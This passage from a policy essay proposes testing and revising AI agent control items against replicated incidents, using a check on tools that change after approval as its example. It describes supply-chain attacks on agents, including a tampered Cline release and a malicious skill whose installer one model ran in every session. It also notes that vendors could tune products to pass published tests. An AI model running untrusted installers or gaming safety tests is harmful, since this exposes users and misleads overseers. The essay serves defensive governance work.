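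The comparison only partly fits, because protecting an engineer who reports a mistake does not protect the employer from a claim for damages, which is probably what an AI company fears more. A law could keep the report itself out of court while still letting victims demand the underlying logs. Without access to those logs, people like PocketOS's customers would be worse off under such a law.

### One item through the procedure

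The people who write a control list can use these reports to revise it in five steps. For each item, they name the failure it addresses, attach a test, try the item on incidents they did not use to write it, record the burden it adds, and then keep, change or drop it. For example, a draft item might read, "Every time an agent calls a tool, software must check it against the version that a person approved."

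The item addresses the failure in which a tool changes after a user has approved it. In the reruns by Wang and colleagues, software prevented this harm by checking a digital fingerprint of the tool's description at every call. The item would include that result, the models involved and the date.

In the test, testers approve a harmless tool, change its description but not its name, and have a script call it. The software must hold the call. Testers then restore the description and change only the tool's code, and the software must again hold the call. A fingerprint of the description would miss the code change, so a company could copy the successful experiment exactly and still fail the test. The software must also let calls to an unchanged tool through without delay.

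The authors should choose the other incidents for testing an item before they know how the item will perform on them. One candidate is the tampered release of the coding tool Cline. Under the item, users who had approved an earlier version would have kept it until someone approved the new one, and a one-day wait would have been enough to avoid the tampered release. People installing Cline for the first time had no approved version to compare it with, so the verdict is "would have reduced the harm".

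The item does worse on a malicious skill (a skill is a package of instructions and programs for an agent). In the replication, GPT-5.6-luna ran the skill's installer in all three sessions. The user had asked for that skill, so a check against the approved version would have found nothing wrong. Two incidents are too few for a decision. A proper trial would include every incident added to a named database over the next six months that involves a faulty or malicious component.

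The company measures the disruption the check causes by recording how many legitimate updates it holds, how long each one waits and how many tasks agents leave unfinished meanwhile. Delays to security fixes are likely to do the most harm. For example, Cline's corrected release would have waited for approval just as the tampered one did.

On this evidence, the item should be changed to cover a tool's code as well as its description, and to include a fast route for urgent fixes. Its stated scope should also be limited to tools that change after approval. Tools that were malicious from the start belong under an item on examining components before first use.

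Dropping an item needs more caution than changing one. If current models no longer make a mistake, an instruction against it may be useless, and deleting it shortens the text an agent has to read. But an enforced limit, such as one on spending, should stay even if the newest models no longer make the mistake, because companies also run older and cheaper models that may still make it. When Wang and colleagues recreated a mistaken transfer of $441,000 in cryptocurrency, none of their five main models repeated the mistake, but the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B did.

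### Who could do this, and when

The agencies that publish a list should decide its wording, but they don't have to run every test. Ezell and colleagues note that regulators may lack the technical expertise to investigate AI incidents. Companies that sell agents are better placed to run the tests before each release. Wang and colleagues built their replications for $3.28 each and put the cost of rerunning the set on one new model at $0.54 to $47.

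Vendors should not be the only testers, since they could adjust a product until it passes the published tests. An independent auditor could keep some incidents secret for the final check, but would need the vendor's cooperation because safety filters can block tests. When Wang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, 30 of the replications gave no result because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

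Tests should run again whenever the model or the product changes, and a well-documented incident should lead to a new test within weeks. The wording of the list can change less often, perhaps once a year, so that organisations have time to implement one version before the next is published.

The United States is working to a much shorter timetable. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

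Eight weeks is too short to test a full set of standards on new incidents, but long enough to publish each standard with the failure it addresses, a test that a company can fail, and a date for its first review. The drafters could also announce now, before anyone knows whether the results will favour the standards, that the first trial will use incidents reported after 31 January.
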